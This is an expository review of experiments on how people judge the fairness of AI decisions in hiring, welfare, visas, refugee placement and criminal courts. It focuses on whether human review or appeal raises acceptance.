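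Few applicants were enthusiastic about AI hiring in general. When asked whether employers have the right to make hiring decisions using AI, they averaged 2.85 out of 5, while their intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted that employers had this right but intended to apply anyway. The number of applications an employer receives is therefore a poor measure of how legitimate people consider its use of AI, even when they can look for work elsewhere.

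The difference in stakes may explain some of the contrast between posts and jobs, since losing a job opportunity is usually worse than losing a post, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Participants in the Facebook and ModerHate studies were bystanders who saw a finished decision about somebody else's post, while Wang and colleagues' job seekers were choosing who would judge them, before they knew the result. This difference in perspective can't be the whole explanation, because Kern and colleagues' respondents also judged decisions about other people and still thought the decisions were fairer when a human made them. An experiment that gave the same participants both decisions, with the same perspective and wording, would show how much of the contrast is due to stakes.

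### When the applicant loses

Lavanchy and colleagues found that applicants considered an algorithm less fair than a human, whether the human decided alone or with an algorithm's help. This was true whether or not the outcome was favourable. The researchers had expected applicants to mind an algorithm more after a rejection, reasoning that rejection makes people look for signs of unfair treatment, while people who get the job have little reason to ask who chose them.

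*For Me or Against Me?* reports a different result from six experiments on decisions within organisations. After an unfavourable decision, people thought AI fairer than a human because they saw it as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened this effect. People also thought favourable decisions fairer than unfavourable ones, whether AI or a human made them, much as Facebook users did with posts.

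These results are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that applicants object to an algorithm screening CVs because they think it will miss what is unusual about them, while employees who have just received bad news worry more that a manager acted out of dislike. In both sets of experiments, the outcome of a decision affected how fair people thought it was, but the findings differ on whether the outcome also changed how people rated AI relative to a human. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people want human review more, or less, after a decision goes against them.

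### AI as a remedy for biased recruiters

Some people want AI in hiring because they distrust human recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an experiment by Choung and colleagues in which online participants thought AI was fairer than humans at judging job applications. In the small user study in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), many job seekers worried more about bias in human recruiters than in AI. They had just used a chat system that explained hiring decisions and gave them advice, and were comparing it with ordinary recruitment as they remembered it. They thought the system was fair because of this feedback, so a human recruiter who gave equally useful feedback might have seemed just as fair.

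The same preference appears in content moderation, where Molina and Sundar found that people who distrusted other humans trusted AI more, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*.

The largest study of this preference concerns the state as an employer. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely AI and human recruiters would be to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people viewed AI more favourably after considering human recruiters, and were more critical of human recruiters after considering AI. These shifts occurred even though respondents learned nothing about whether any particular system was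 fair.

Human review could lower acceptance among people who want AI because they consider recruiters prejudiced, since a human could overrule it. Wang and colleagues' experiment offers little sign that many job seekers feel this way. Among those who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose the ones with a human more often than the ones where AI decided alone. The remaining 23% don't all prefer AI, because each person made only eight choices, between systems that also differed in five other ways. The standard deviation of these individual scores was 0.30, only slightly above the 0.27 that chance alone would have produced if every applicant had wanted a human equally. Women, who might seem to have more to fear from a biased recruiter, valued human involvement slightly more than men did, at 28.9 points against 25.3.

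## Experiments on welfare, visas and refugee placement

The experiments don't clearly show that people want a human involved in benefit or visa decisions more than in hiring, even though a benefit claimant can't turn to another government the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer. When people in the UK chose between systems for deciding visas, human involvement mattered much less to them than accuracy. In the US, human involvement raised fairness ratings for refugee placement about as much as it did for hiring. Some of the difference between these results probably comes from how the researchers described the human's role, which ranged from a full second analysis of the case to a percentage share of the decision.

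### Faster benefits, more wrongful refusals

The main attraction of AI in a benefits office is speed, and the main danger is that it will refuse people who qualify. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how much of that risk they would accept for a quicker decision. An earlier version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), included two of the three studies.

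In February 2022 the researchers recruited 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error rate, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

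On average, they accepted 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful rejections for each week saved. In a UK study that September, 1,462 people considered Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households, with a stated wait of four weeks. They accepted 5 points for each week saved. A week was a quarter of the British wait but an eighth of the American one, so people in both countries accepted about 0.2 points of extra error for each 1% off the wait. A third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs in December 2024, found the same rate.

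It is less clear how many extra errors people thought they were accepting. In the third study, participants learned that public servants wrongly rejected 30% of claims, so "10% more" meant 33%, not 40%. On that reading, participants would accept less than one additional wrongful rejection per hundred claims to save one week out of eight. In the two earlier studies, people could have read "5% more" as a relative increase or as percentage points, so their real tolerance for errors may be well below 2.4 or 5 points.

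When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, UK participants slightly preferred the human, with an average rating of 45.4, where 50 is neutral.

Benefit claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide. The average gap was 5.9 points in the first US study and 5.7 in the UK, and claimants gave the lower average rating for every combination of speed and accuracy. The gap was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the UK. In the US it was largest, at about 13 points, when the AI was only a little faster and a little less accurate, so fear of a very inaccurate system can't be the main reason for it.

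In the third study, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, and claimants 11 points more likely. The two groups weighed errors almost equally. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the programs differed only in speed and accuracy, so the study couldn't show what those priorities were.

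The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants in the first US study overestimated claimants' ratings of AI by 6.4 points. In the UK, where participants earned 3 pence for each guess within 5 points of the true average, non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. The real gap between the groups there was 5.7 points, so non-claimants' guesses implied a gap of only about 1.5 points. Non-claimants who had claimed benefits before, or who knew a claimant, were not detectably better at guessing.

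Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US. In the UK they were off by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Claimants seem to understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them, although the US comparison is weak because only a fifth of that sample were claimants.

National surveys will somewhat overstate acceptance among the people whose income depends on welfare decisions, because most respondents aren't claiming benefits. Respondents who try to answer on claimants' behalf won't correct the error, because they think claimants agree with them.

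### Offering an appeal

In the UK study, researchers tested human review by telling a randomly chosen group that claimants could appeal to public servants if they were unhappy with the AI's decision. People in that group were more likely to believe an appeal was possible, but their preference between the AI and a public servant hardly changed.

The estimated effect of the appeal was 0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). The 5.7-point gap between claimants and non-claimants was 0.09 on a similar scale, so the appeal probably moved ratings by around 2 points out of 100 and is unlikely to have moved them by more than 5. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, describes this as a slight increase in trust that left people's basic view of the AI unchanged, but the journal article reports no statistically significant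 effect on preferences.

This experiment tested only an appeal. No participant read about an official who checked refusals before they took effect, so the result doesn't show how much human approval would help.

Dong and colleagues don't explain why the appeal had so little effect. An appeal may not prevent the harm people were weighing, since a claimant who wins still goes without money in the meantime, and the number of wrongful rejections shown to participants stayed the same. Or many British participants may have assumed they could appeal anyway, since claimants can already challenge benefit decisions.

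The second explanation would fit with the UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, where trust and perceived control fell sharply when the description drew attention to obstacles such as being unable to challenge a decision. If people take a right of appeal for granted, mentioning it would add little trust, even though removing it would reduce trust a lot.

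### Visas and parking permits

Removing the appeal did greatly reduce support for a system in a conjoint experiment by Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. In December 2019, they asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between pairs of systems for processing work visas, and then between pairs for residents' parking permits. Every system used an algorithm. Half the participants read that the council had little discretion over parking permits because they depended on where people lived, while the other half read that it had a lot because they depended on need and caring responsibilities.

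The table shows how much each change altered the probability that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm makes 25% of the decision instead of 100% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
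| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

For visas, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% increased acceptance by 8 points, twice as much as the largest increase in human involvement did. If the benefit of accuracy rises steadily over that range, people would have traded that increase in human involvement for five more correct decisions per hundred.

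Horvath and colleagues suggest that people may judge the legitimacy of these systems mainly by whether they deliver accurate results at a reasonable cost. That could be right, especially for routine, low-stakes decisions such as parking permits. But the size of each effect also depends on how widely the researchers varied the feature, and few people would ignore differences as large as the ones in accuracy and cost. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time makes twenty times as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time, and £100 is ten times £10.

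Human involvement, by contrast, varied over a narrow and rather unclear range. The least human option had the algorithm make 100% of the decision, with an administrator who "processes the application". In the most human option, the algorithm still made 25% of the decision, so no system left it entirely to an official. Making a quarter of a decision could mean handling one case in four or one part of every case.

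Wang and colleagues gave job seekers a much clearer choice between AI deciding alone and a human deciding after an AI suggestion, and the job seekers favored the human by 28.7 points. The visa and job-seeker experiments took place in different countries, years apart, and concerned different decisions, so wording can't explain the whole difference in results. Still, the 4 points for visas probably underestimate what a clearly described human reviewer would add.

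Both experiments suggest that people don't see the human chiefly as a safeguard against a bad algorithm. Job seekers' preference for a human didn't grow with the AI's error rate, and people in the UK were no more forgiving of inaccurate algorithms when a human did more of the work.

When parking permits depended on need, people seemed to prefer systems in which the human made 25% of the decision, with no detectable benefit from a larger share. This complicates the idea that people want a human wherever a decision calls for judgement. Perhaps they worried that officials with wide discretion would favour some neighbours over others. The evidence for preferring a 25% share is thin, though, because the 4-point gain met only a loose standard of statistical significance.

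People who would rather deal with an administrator than an app chose visa systems with no human involvement 47% of the time and systems with the most human involvement 54% of the time. People who preferred apps showed no such pattern.

UK residents don't apply for UK work visas, so the participants were judging a procedure for other people. The parking results are closer to a test of what people want for themselves. Non-claimants guessed poorly about claimants, which is a reason not to assume that visa applicants would make the same choices as the visa participants, although those participants weren't asked to guess what applicants wanted.

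### Placing refugees

After a country admits refugees, officials may have to decide where each will live. An algorithm can help by predicting where a refugee is most likely to find work. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared four ways of making this decision and tested the same four on school admissions and policing. In the school scenario, a board chose pupils by their chances of graduating. In the policing scenario, a senior officer predicted where violent assaults would happen and could order body searches of everyone in a small area.

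The 1,598 participants were American online workers. Each read about one way of making decisions, applied to all three scenarios, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

| Who decides | Refugee placement | School admissions | Police searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, without an algorithm | 5.00 | 5.15 | 4.51 |
| Human, who always analyses the case as well as seeing the algorithm's assessment | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.02 |
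| Human, who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.94 | 4.86 | 4.74 |
| Algorithm, which no human can override | 4.71 | 4.70 | 4.50 |

Adding a human who always analysed the case raised the rating by 0.58 points for refugee placement, 0.59 for school admissions and 0.52 for police body searches. These gains are roughly a third of a standard deviation, close to the gain from adding a hiring manager in the experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues. Although body searches are coercive, adding a human raised their rating no more than it did for school admissions.

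Unlike in hiring, the combination also scored higher than a human alone, by 0.31 points on average. The hiring manager used an algorithm to help screen CVs, and applicants may have thought this let the manager skip some of the reading. Here the official did all the usual work and also received a second assessment. This arrangement is expensive, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge, because it saves no human labour.

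In their less labour-intensive alternative, which comes close to nominal review, the official has full authority to decide but usually relies on the algorithm and analyses only some of the cases. Averaged over the three scenarios, this scored 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone, just over a third of the gain from an official who analysed every case. People evidently care about the work the reviewer does as well as the reviewer's formal power.

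However, participants rated an official who usually followed the algorithm about the same overall as one who worked without it (4.84 against 4.89). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people are fairly open to moderate delegation. School admissions were an exception. Replacing the board's full analysis with occasional checks lowered the rating there by a statistically significant 0.29 points.

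An agency could describe human review far more vaguely. In an online experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki (2021) studied how an assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" affects public trust in AI. The paper's title, as the University of Tokyo lists it, stresses the importance of this assurance. The phrase could describe an official who studies every file or one who opens only a few. The American ratings suggest that people would value the assurance less if they knew the official opened only a few.

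### What perceived accuracy explains

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked how accurate participants expected each procedure to be, on a scale from 1 to 7. An official who always did a separate analysis scored 5.2, an official who usually relied on the algorithm 5.01, an official alone 4.90 and the algorithm alone 4.83. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, so people rated the algorithm as less fair than an official without expecting it to be noticeably less accurate.

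A further analysis estimated that these expectations accounted for a considerable part of the advantage in fairness that the human with an algorithm had over the human alone, but almost none of the disadvantage of the algorithm alone. People apparently like having two assessments because they expect fewer mistakes, but object to an algorithm alone for some other reason.

Participants rated a procedure's fairness and then its accuracy, so some may have called it accurate because they already thought it was fair. The analysis would then overstate the importance of accuracy, which strengthens the case that people object to the algorithm for other reasons.

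This is compatible with the visa experiment, even though accuracy had the largest positive effect there. Accuracy can matter a great deal to people without explaining why they object to AI, as long as they think AI and officials are about equally accurate. The visa experiment supplied accuracy figures that differed widely between systems, while the refugee experiment gave none, and people's own guesses about the accuracy of AI and officials hardly differed.

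Giving reasons for a decision may be another way to make it seem fairer. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found this effect in an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision. Reasons could also make an appeal more useful, since a person who knows why the office refused a claim knows what to dispute.

### Why policing scores low

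An official working without an algorithm scored 4.51 for police searches, about half a point lower than for refugee placement and 0.64 lower than for school admissions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

The searches could also explain the drop, since searching everyone in an area is harsher than choosing a school or a town. But dislike of the searches should lower the ratings whoever orders them, and the algorithm that no human could overrule scored only about 0.2 points lower for police searches than for the other two decisions. That dislike can therefore plausibly explain about 0.2 points of the drop. The rest appears only when a police officer decides, which suggests distrust of the officer.

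As a result, replacing the officer with an algorithm made no difference to perceived fairness (4.51 against 4.50), but adding an algorithm to the officer's analysis raised it by half a point. Low ratings for a coercive decision made by AI are therefore weak evidence that people object to AI, unless researchers also measure ratings of the same decision made by a human.

The absolute scores need more caution than the differences between them. All four procedures scored above the midpoint in all three scenarios, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people found them all acceptable. But 63% of the participants were men and more than three-quarters had a degree, and both groups gave higher ratings than other participants. The wider public would probably have given lower ratings.

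### Refusing asylum

These experiments don't show how people would react if AI refused asylum. The University of Copenhagen's *Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum-Seekers and Refugees (AFAR)* project treats allocating refugees and deciding who counts as a refugee as separate areas, and the difference matters for public acceptance.

A poor placement may leave a refugee in a town with few suitable jobs, whereas a wrongful refusal can end in deportation to the place the person fled. Placement can also give refugees more control, because some algorithms use their preferences to match them with towns. Match'In's *When Algorithms Support Rather Than Decide* presents its matching tool as an aid to placement decisions.

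Accuracy is also much easier to measure in refugee placement than in asylum decisions. Officials can find out whether a refugee got a job, but they rarely learn what happened to someone they sent away. They also can't know what would have happened to someone they allowed to stay if that person had been sent away. According to Verfassungsblog's *Introduction to the Symposium on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (2025), the legal scholars Hertz, Hamilton Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen oppose wholesale automation of asylum decisions for this reason, but see a role for AI in steering officials away from common errors.

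This limits what we can learn about asylum from the visa experiment. Participants were much more likely to choose a system with a promised accuracy of 99%, and no government could honestly make that promise about asylum claims. Without it, people might care more about who decides, though this is a guess.

Surveys have asked about AI in asylum cases, but none of the experiments described here randomly varied whether an official had to approve an AI's refusal of asylum, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Researchers could run a simple experiment that presents the same refusal as coming from an official, from an AI, or from an AI with an official's approval, and adds a fourth version with an appeal.

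None of the closest experiments covers the whole question. In *What makes asylum policies fair?*, Dražanová and Ruhs asked representative samples in Germany and Italy to compare asylum procedures, none of which involved AI. People cared whether asylum seekers could appeal and get legal advice, whether the host country could cap applications, and whether EU countries shared responsibility. Whether the applicants were Syrian, Sudanese or of unstated nationality made no significant difference.

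People may disagree about whom a fair procedure should protect. *The moral conflict underpinning public perceptions of fairness in asylum decision-making* links concern for fair treatment of asylum seekers to values such as care and equality, and concern for the host community to loyalty and authority. A human reviewer might reassure people who emphasize care and equality that applicants will get a proper hearing, while people who emphasize loyalty and authority might care more about how many applicants the system admits.

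Another experiment, in five countries, did involve automation, but in border checks. Verfassungsblog's *Public Perceptions Of Biometric Checks And Their Legal Significance* (2025) reports that people didn't consistently prefer automated checks to human border guards, and that their judgements varied with the group of travellers. Views about border checks are a poor guide to views about asylum decisions, because a border check usually takes place in front of the traveller and often concerns identity, while an asylum decision depends on whether an account of frightening events is true and what would happen if the person went home.

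## Experiments on sentencing, bail and parole

Researchers studying criminal courts have run much of the experiment that is missing for asylum. They told different people that the same decision was made by a judge, by an AI, or by a judge who consulted an AI. Americans rate the AI as less fair than the judge, but the gap is smaller than one would expect from the surveys on sentencing, and adding a judge closes most or all of it. It is less clear whether judges damage their own standing by using AI. The experiments cover sentencing and bail but not parole, for which the Rutgers survey is still the best evidence on public opinion.

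### What people want from a court

Much of this research starts from procedural justice theory, which holds that people judge a decision partly by how the authority reached it. They are more willing to accept a ruling, even an unfavorable one, if the court listened to them, treated them neutrally and with respect, and gave reasons.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia focus on hearings and reasons. A hearing lets people try to influence the result, but they often value one even when it has little effect, because if they feel that somebody listened, it shows them that the court takes them seriously. Reasons matter most to the losing side, which wants evidence that the court was impartial.

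It is unclear how this applies to AI. If a hearing comforts people only because the listener understands them, a hearing before a machine wouldn't comfort them. People may also care less about software's reasons if they think it has no prejudices. But people treat computers somewhat like other people. For example, they rate a computer more gently when they enter the rating on that same computer. So they might value a hearing before an algorithm too.

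### Replacing the judge

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia recruited 1,710 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories in which a decision went against a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another, a court denied him bail before his trial on a drugs charge. In the third, he received the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing had a fatal heart attack.

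The stories described either a human or an algorithm making the decision, and presented both as highly competent. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 |

On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.2 points wider for the sentence than for the refund, but this difference was not statistically significant. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia take this as a sign that higher stakes and moral judgement don't add to the human advantage. However, the gap for sentencing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 points narrower to 0.65 points wider than the gap for refunds, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people want a human more when the state uses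 force.

Oddly, participants rated an algorithm that imposed a 15-year prison sentence as fairer than a human who refused a refund. The researchers suggest that distrust of private arbitration may explain this. Another possible explanation is that many participants thought a bank robber whose victim died deserved a long sentence, and people tend to rate a procedure as fairer when they like its result.

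Participants rated the fairness of algorithmic sentencing at 4.42, above the midpoint of the scale, although seven in ten people in Global Dialogues said AI should never set a sentence. The two results are compatible because the experiment asked about fairness rather than acceptability. Participants also read a story that praised the algorithm and described it as already in use by the state, and none of them saw a human judge for comparison.

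A larger gap appeared in a case with no punishment. Yalcin and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked 608 Americans from an online work platform to imagine that they and their partner had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. Trust, which combined ratings of fairness, lack of bias, predictability and trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 9, averaged 6.64 for the judge and 5.71 for the algorithm. In a repeat with 1,214 people, the averages were 6.58 and 5.65. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation.

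Participants in the first divorce experiment were much less willing to take their case to court if an algorithm would decide it. Willingness fell from 8.39 to 5.61 on an 11-point scale, or one standard deviation, even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. Trust ratings can therefore understate how much people want to avoid an AI judge. Unlike these participants, criminal defendants cannot choose whether to go to court.

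The gap in trust was probably wider than the gap in John Smith's cases because participants imagined their own divorce, or because the researchers measured trust as well as fairness. But participants strongly preferred a human judge even for a divorce that both sides had agreed to, which suggests that coercion is not the main reason people want one.

Yalcin and colleagues also found that people trusted the algorithm even less when the case included emotional details, such as a partner's mental health problems. In the first experiment, complicated property arrangements had no such effect. Sentencing often depends on emotional details too, such as the stress a defendant was under and whether they feel remorse.

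### A hearing or an explanation

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. In the versions that people could follow, the judge or algorithm used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had mattered. The researchers note that this differs from giving him reasons for the outcome. They did not vary neutrality or respectful treatment.

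A larger experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 Americans and only the bail story, tested whether these features raise an algorithm's fairness rating as much as a judge's. Overall, the algorithm's rating was 0.58 points lower than the judge's, about a third of a standard deviation. The table shows how much each feature raised the rating.

| Change to the bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
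| John has a hearing | +0.36 | +0.23 |
| Anyone can follow how the decision was made | +0.34 | +0.26 |

Both features made the algorithm seem fairer, but neither narrowed its gap with the human judge, because each helped the judge at least as much. The differences between the columns are not statistically significant, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that people don't see a hearing before a machine as meaningless. That seems right, though people may well value it less than a hearing before a human. In the 2020 experiment, too, a hearing added less for the algorithm (0.13 points) than for the human (0.47). In the two experiments combined, it added about 0.17 points less for the algorithm, a difference just short of statistical significance.

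The researchers suggest that courts could offset the algorithm's disadvantage by adding a hearing and a flowchart. An algorithm with both scored about as well as a judge with neither. This could help courts that can't afford enough judges to hear everyone. But where a judge is available, the court could hold the same hearing with the judge and keep the judge's advantage over the algorithm.

Giving reasons may do more than a flowchart to narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach ran an experiment on refugee placement, daycare and university admissions, but not prison sentences. They found that sufficiently individual reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap. Perhaps a reason that mentions someone's circumstances reassures them that the system considered their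 case, while a flowchart shows only that it applies the same steps to everyone.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also examined why people considered the algorithm less fair in the bail case. They estimate that beliefs about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether he felt able to put his case explained only 2%. They infer that the judge's advantage comes more from people expecting better work than from the judge being human, and that it could disappear if people came to see AI as more accurate.

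This argument matters because it implies that better AI could eventually replace the reviewer without making courts seem less fair. But the evidence for it is shaky. Participants again rated fairness before accuracy, which can make accuracy seem more important than it is. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, accuracy explained almost none of the algorithm's disadvantage. And participants had already been told in the bail story that the algorithm could predict risks "to a very high degree of accuracy", so an official assurance evidently isn't enough to remove doubts about accuracy.

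### Adding a judge

Courts that use algorithms usually leave the final decision to a judge. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The decisions concerned sentencing, bail and arbitration, and came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

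Adding human review eliminated the fairness gap. If the gap was about as wide as in the earlier experiments, review raised fairness ratings by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. This increase is close to those Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for refugee placement and school admissions, which again suggests that people don't value human review much more when decisions are coercive.

A smaller experiment in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar result. Its 264 participants considered AI judges less fair than human judges, both in their procedures and in how they treated people, but saw little difference between human judges and decisions made jointly with AI. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

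According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's summary of the research, some participants in the larger study read that the judge reviewed the case thoroughly, and others read that the review was brief. Even a brief review closed the gap. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which an authority uses nominal oversight to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

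Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's earlier experiment was more reassuring on this point, because participants gave much less credit to an official who usually relied on the algorithm. The wording may explain the difference, since a judge who reviews a case briefly has still looked at it, while an official who usually relies on the algorithm leaves some cases unexamined. People may care much more about whether anyone looks at a case than about how long they spend on it. If so, a court could gain most of the approval that human review brings by having a judge spend a few minutes on each case.

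The judge's involvement closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. One possible explanation is that a reviewer reassures people only as far as they trust the reviewer. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said the courts and law enforcement treated Black people less fairly than White people.

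In these experiments, the AI formally advises the judge, but when the judge reviews that advice only briefly, this is close to having a human approve the AI's decision. None of the studies compared the two arrangements directly.

Barysė and Sarel (2023) surveyed 296 people in Lithuania for their exploratory study *Algorithms in the court*. They divided a judge's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, and asked how much automation would give the fairest outcome at each stage. Respondents preferred a moderate amount of automation for gathering information and less for the other three stages.

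At the lowest level of automation for carrying out the decision, a computer acted only after a human approved. At higher levels, the human had a limited time to veto the decision or could override it only afterwards. The preference for less automation is therefore closer to a preference for human approval than for an appeal, although some respondents wanted no automation at all. Legal professionals were more sceptical of automation at this stage than others were. The researchers chose Lithuania partly because they could easily recruit lawyers and people with court experience there, so the answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

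### Judges who rely on AI

More than 60% of US federal judges who responded to a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). If people think less of a judge who consults AI, human review could make them more accepting of the AI but less accepting of the judge.

Fine and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,800 Americans, in equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. In each story, the judge relied on expertise alone, on both expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. Participants rated the judge's legitimacy and the fairness of the process from 1 to 5, and picked words that fitted the story, such as "honesty" or "biased". The word score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones.

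| Measure | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone guides the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Consulting AI lowered the legitimacy rating by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and relying on it entirely lowered the rating by about two-fifths. These drops look small partly because most of the questions were about judges in general, and a story about one judge is unlikely to change people's opinion of all judges. For example, only one of the four questions on procedural justice was about the judge in the story. If answers to the other three didn't change, that judge's rating fell by about 0.4 points for consulting AI and 0.9 points for relying on it entirely.

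The word scores support this reading, falling by 0.4 standard deviations when the judge consulted AI and by 1.2 when the judge let AI decide. People also chose more negative words for AI use in sentencing than in bail, although the loss of legitimacy was about the same in both.

So AI advice does seem to make people view a judge less favourably. Ric Simmons (2018), whose work Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite, likewise found that people were sceptical of judges who used predictive algorithms. But Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found no remaining gap in perceived fairness between judges with and without AI. Perhaps people consider the procedure fair enough but think a little less of a judge who needs help. The studies also used different stories and questions, and the effect of AI advice may be small enough to appear in one and not the other.

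The harm of relying entirely on AI is easier to establish. Participants rated a judge who did so lower on every measure, and such a judge provides nominal review at best. Yet a brief review satisfied most people in the 2026 experiments. People seem to accept a judge who does little review, but not one who hands over the decision. A court that presents nominal review as real would therefore risk its judges' reputation, and the system's, if the public found out.

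Fine and colleagues suggest, based on Black participants' higher legitimacy ratings, that they were more open to AI in court. But those ratings are averages that include ratings of a judge who used no AI, and the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ detectably between racial groups. The finding that a judge's review only partly reassured Black liberals is better evidence, because it comes from comparing their ratings of courts with and without a judge.

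People who believed that judges trusted AI also trusted it more themselves, and the link was stronger among Black participants than White ones. The researchers see this as a sign that judges can influence public trust. It could equally mean that people who trust AI assume judges do too.

### What risk scores change in court

People's ratings of imaginary judges don't show how AI affects real judges' decisions. US courts have used risk-assessment tools for years to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence on how well these tools predict, how they compare with judges, and what happens when judges see the tools' scores.

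Most of the tools are fairly simple statistical formulas, unlike the advanced machine learning in John Smith's bail case. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, calculates its scores from nine factors. Pennsylvania's parole board is an exception, as it uses a tool that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

The tools are only moderately accurate. The pretrial tools in one systematic review had a 64% to 73% chance of giving a higher score to a defendant who went on to offend or miss court than to one who didn't. Guessing would have a 50% chance. Participants who read about a highly accurate algorithm were therefore rating a tool considerably more accurate than those most courts have.

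The tools also seem to have a modest effect on decisions. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with the tools, and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so other differences between courts may explain these figures more than the tools do.

The first randomised trial in a real court gives stronger evidence. Judges saw PSA scores in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary analysis, found little overall effect on judges' decisions or arrestees' later behaviour. It found hints that the scores made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. Later analyses of 1,891 cases, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found no significant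 change in how often judges misjudged the risk of reoffending.

Judges who saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. This figure overstates the PSA's influence, because judges would often have made the same decisions without it. They had good reason to overrule it, since the PSA on its own recommended unnecessarily harsh bail conditions more often than the judges imposed them.

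A better tool might help more. In a simulation based on past bail decisions, a machine-learning algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Courts would get those gains only if judges followed the algorithm, and judges often overrule the tools they have. Virginia's risk tool for sentencing influenced judges less over time. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's recommendations implied, which could reflect judicial bias.

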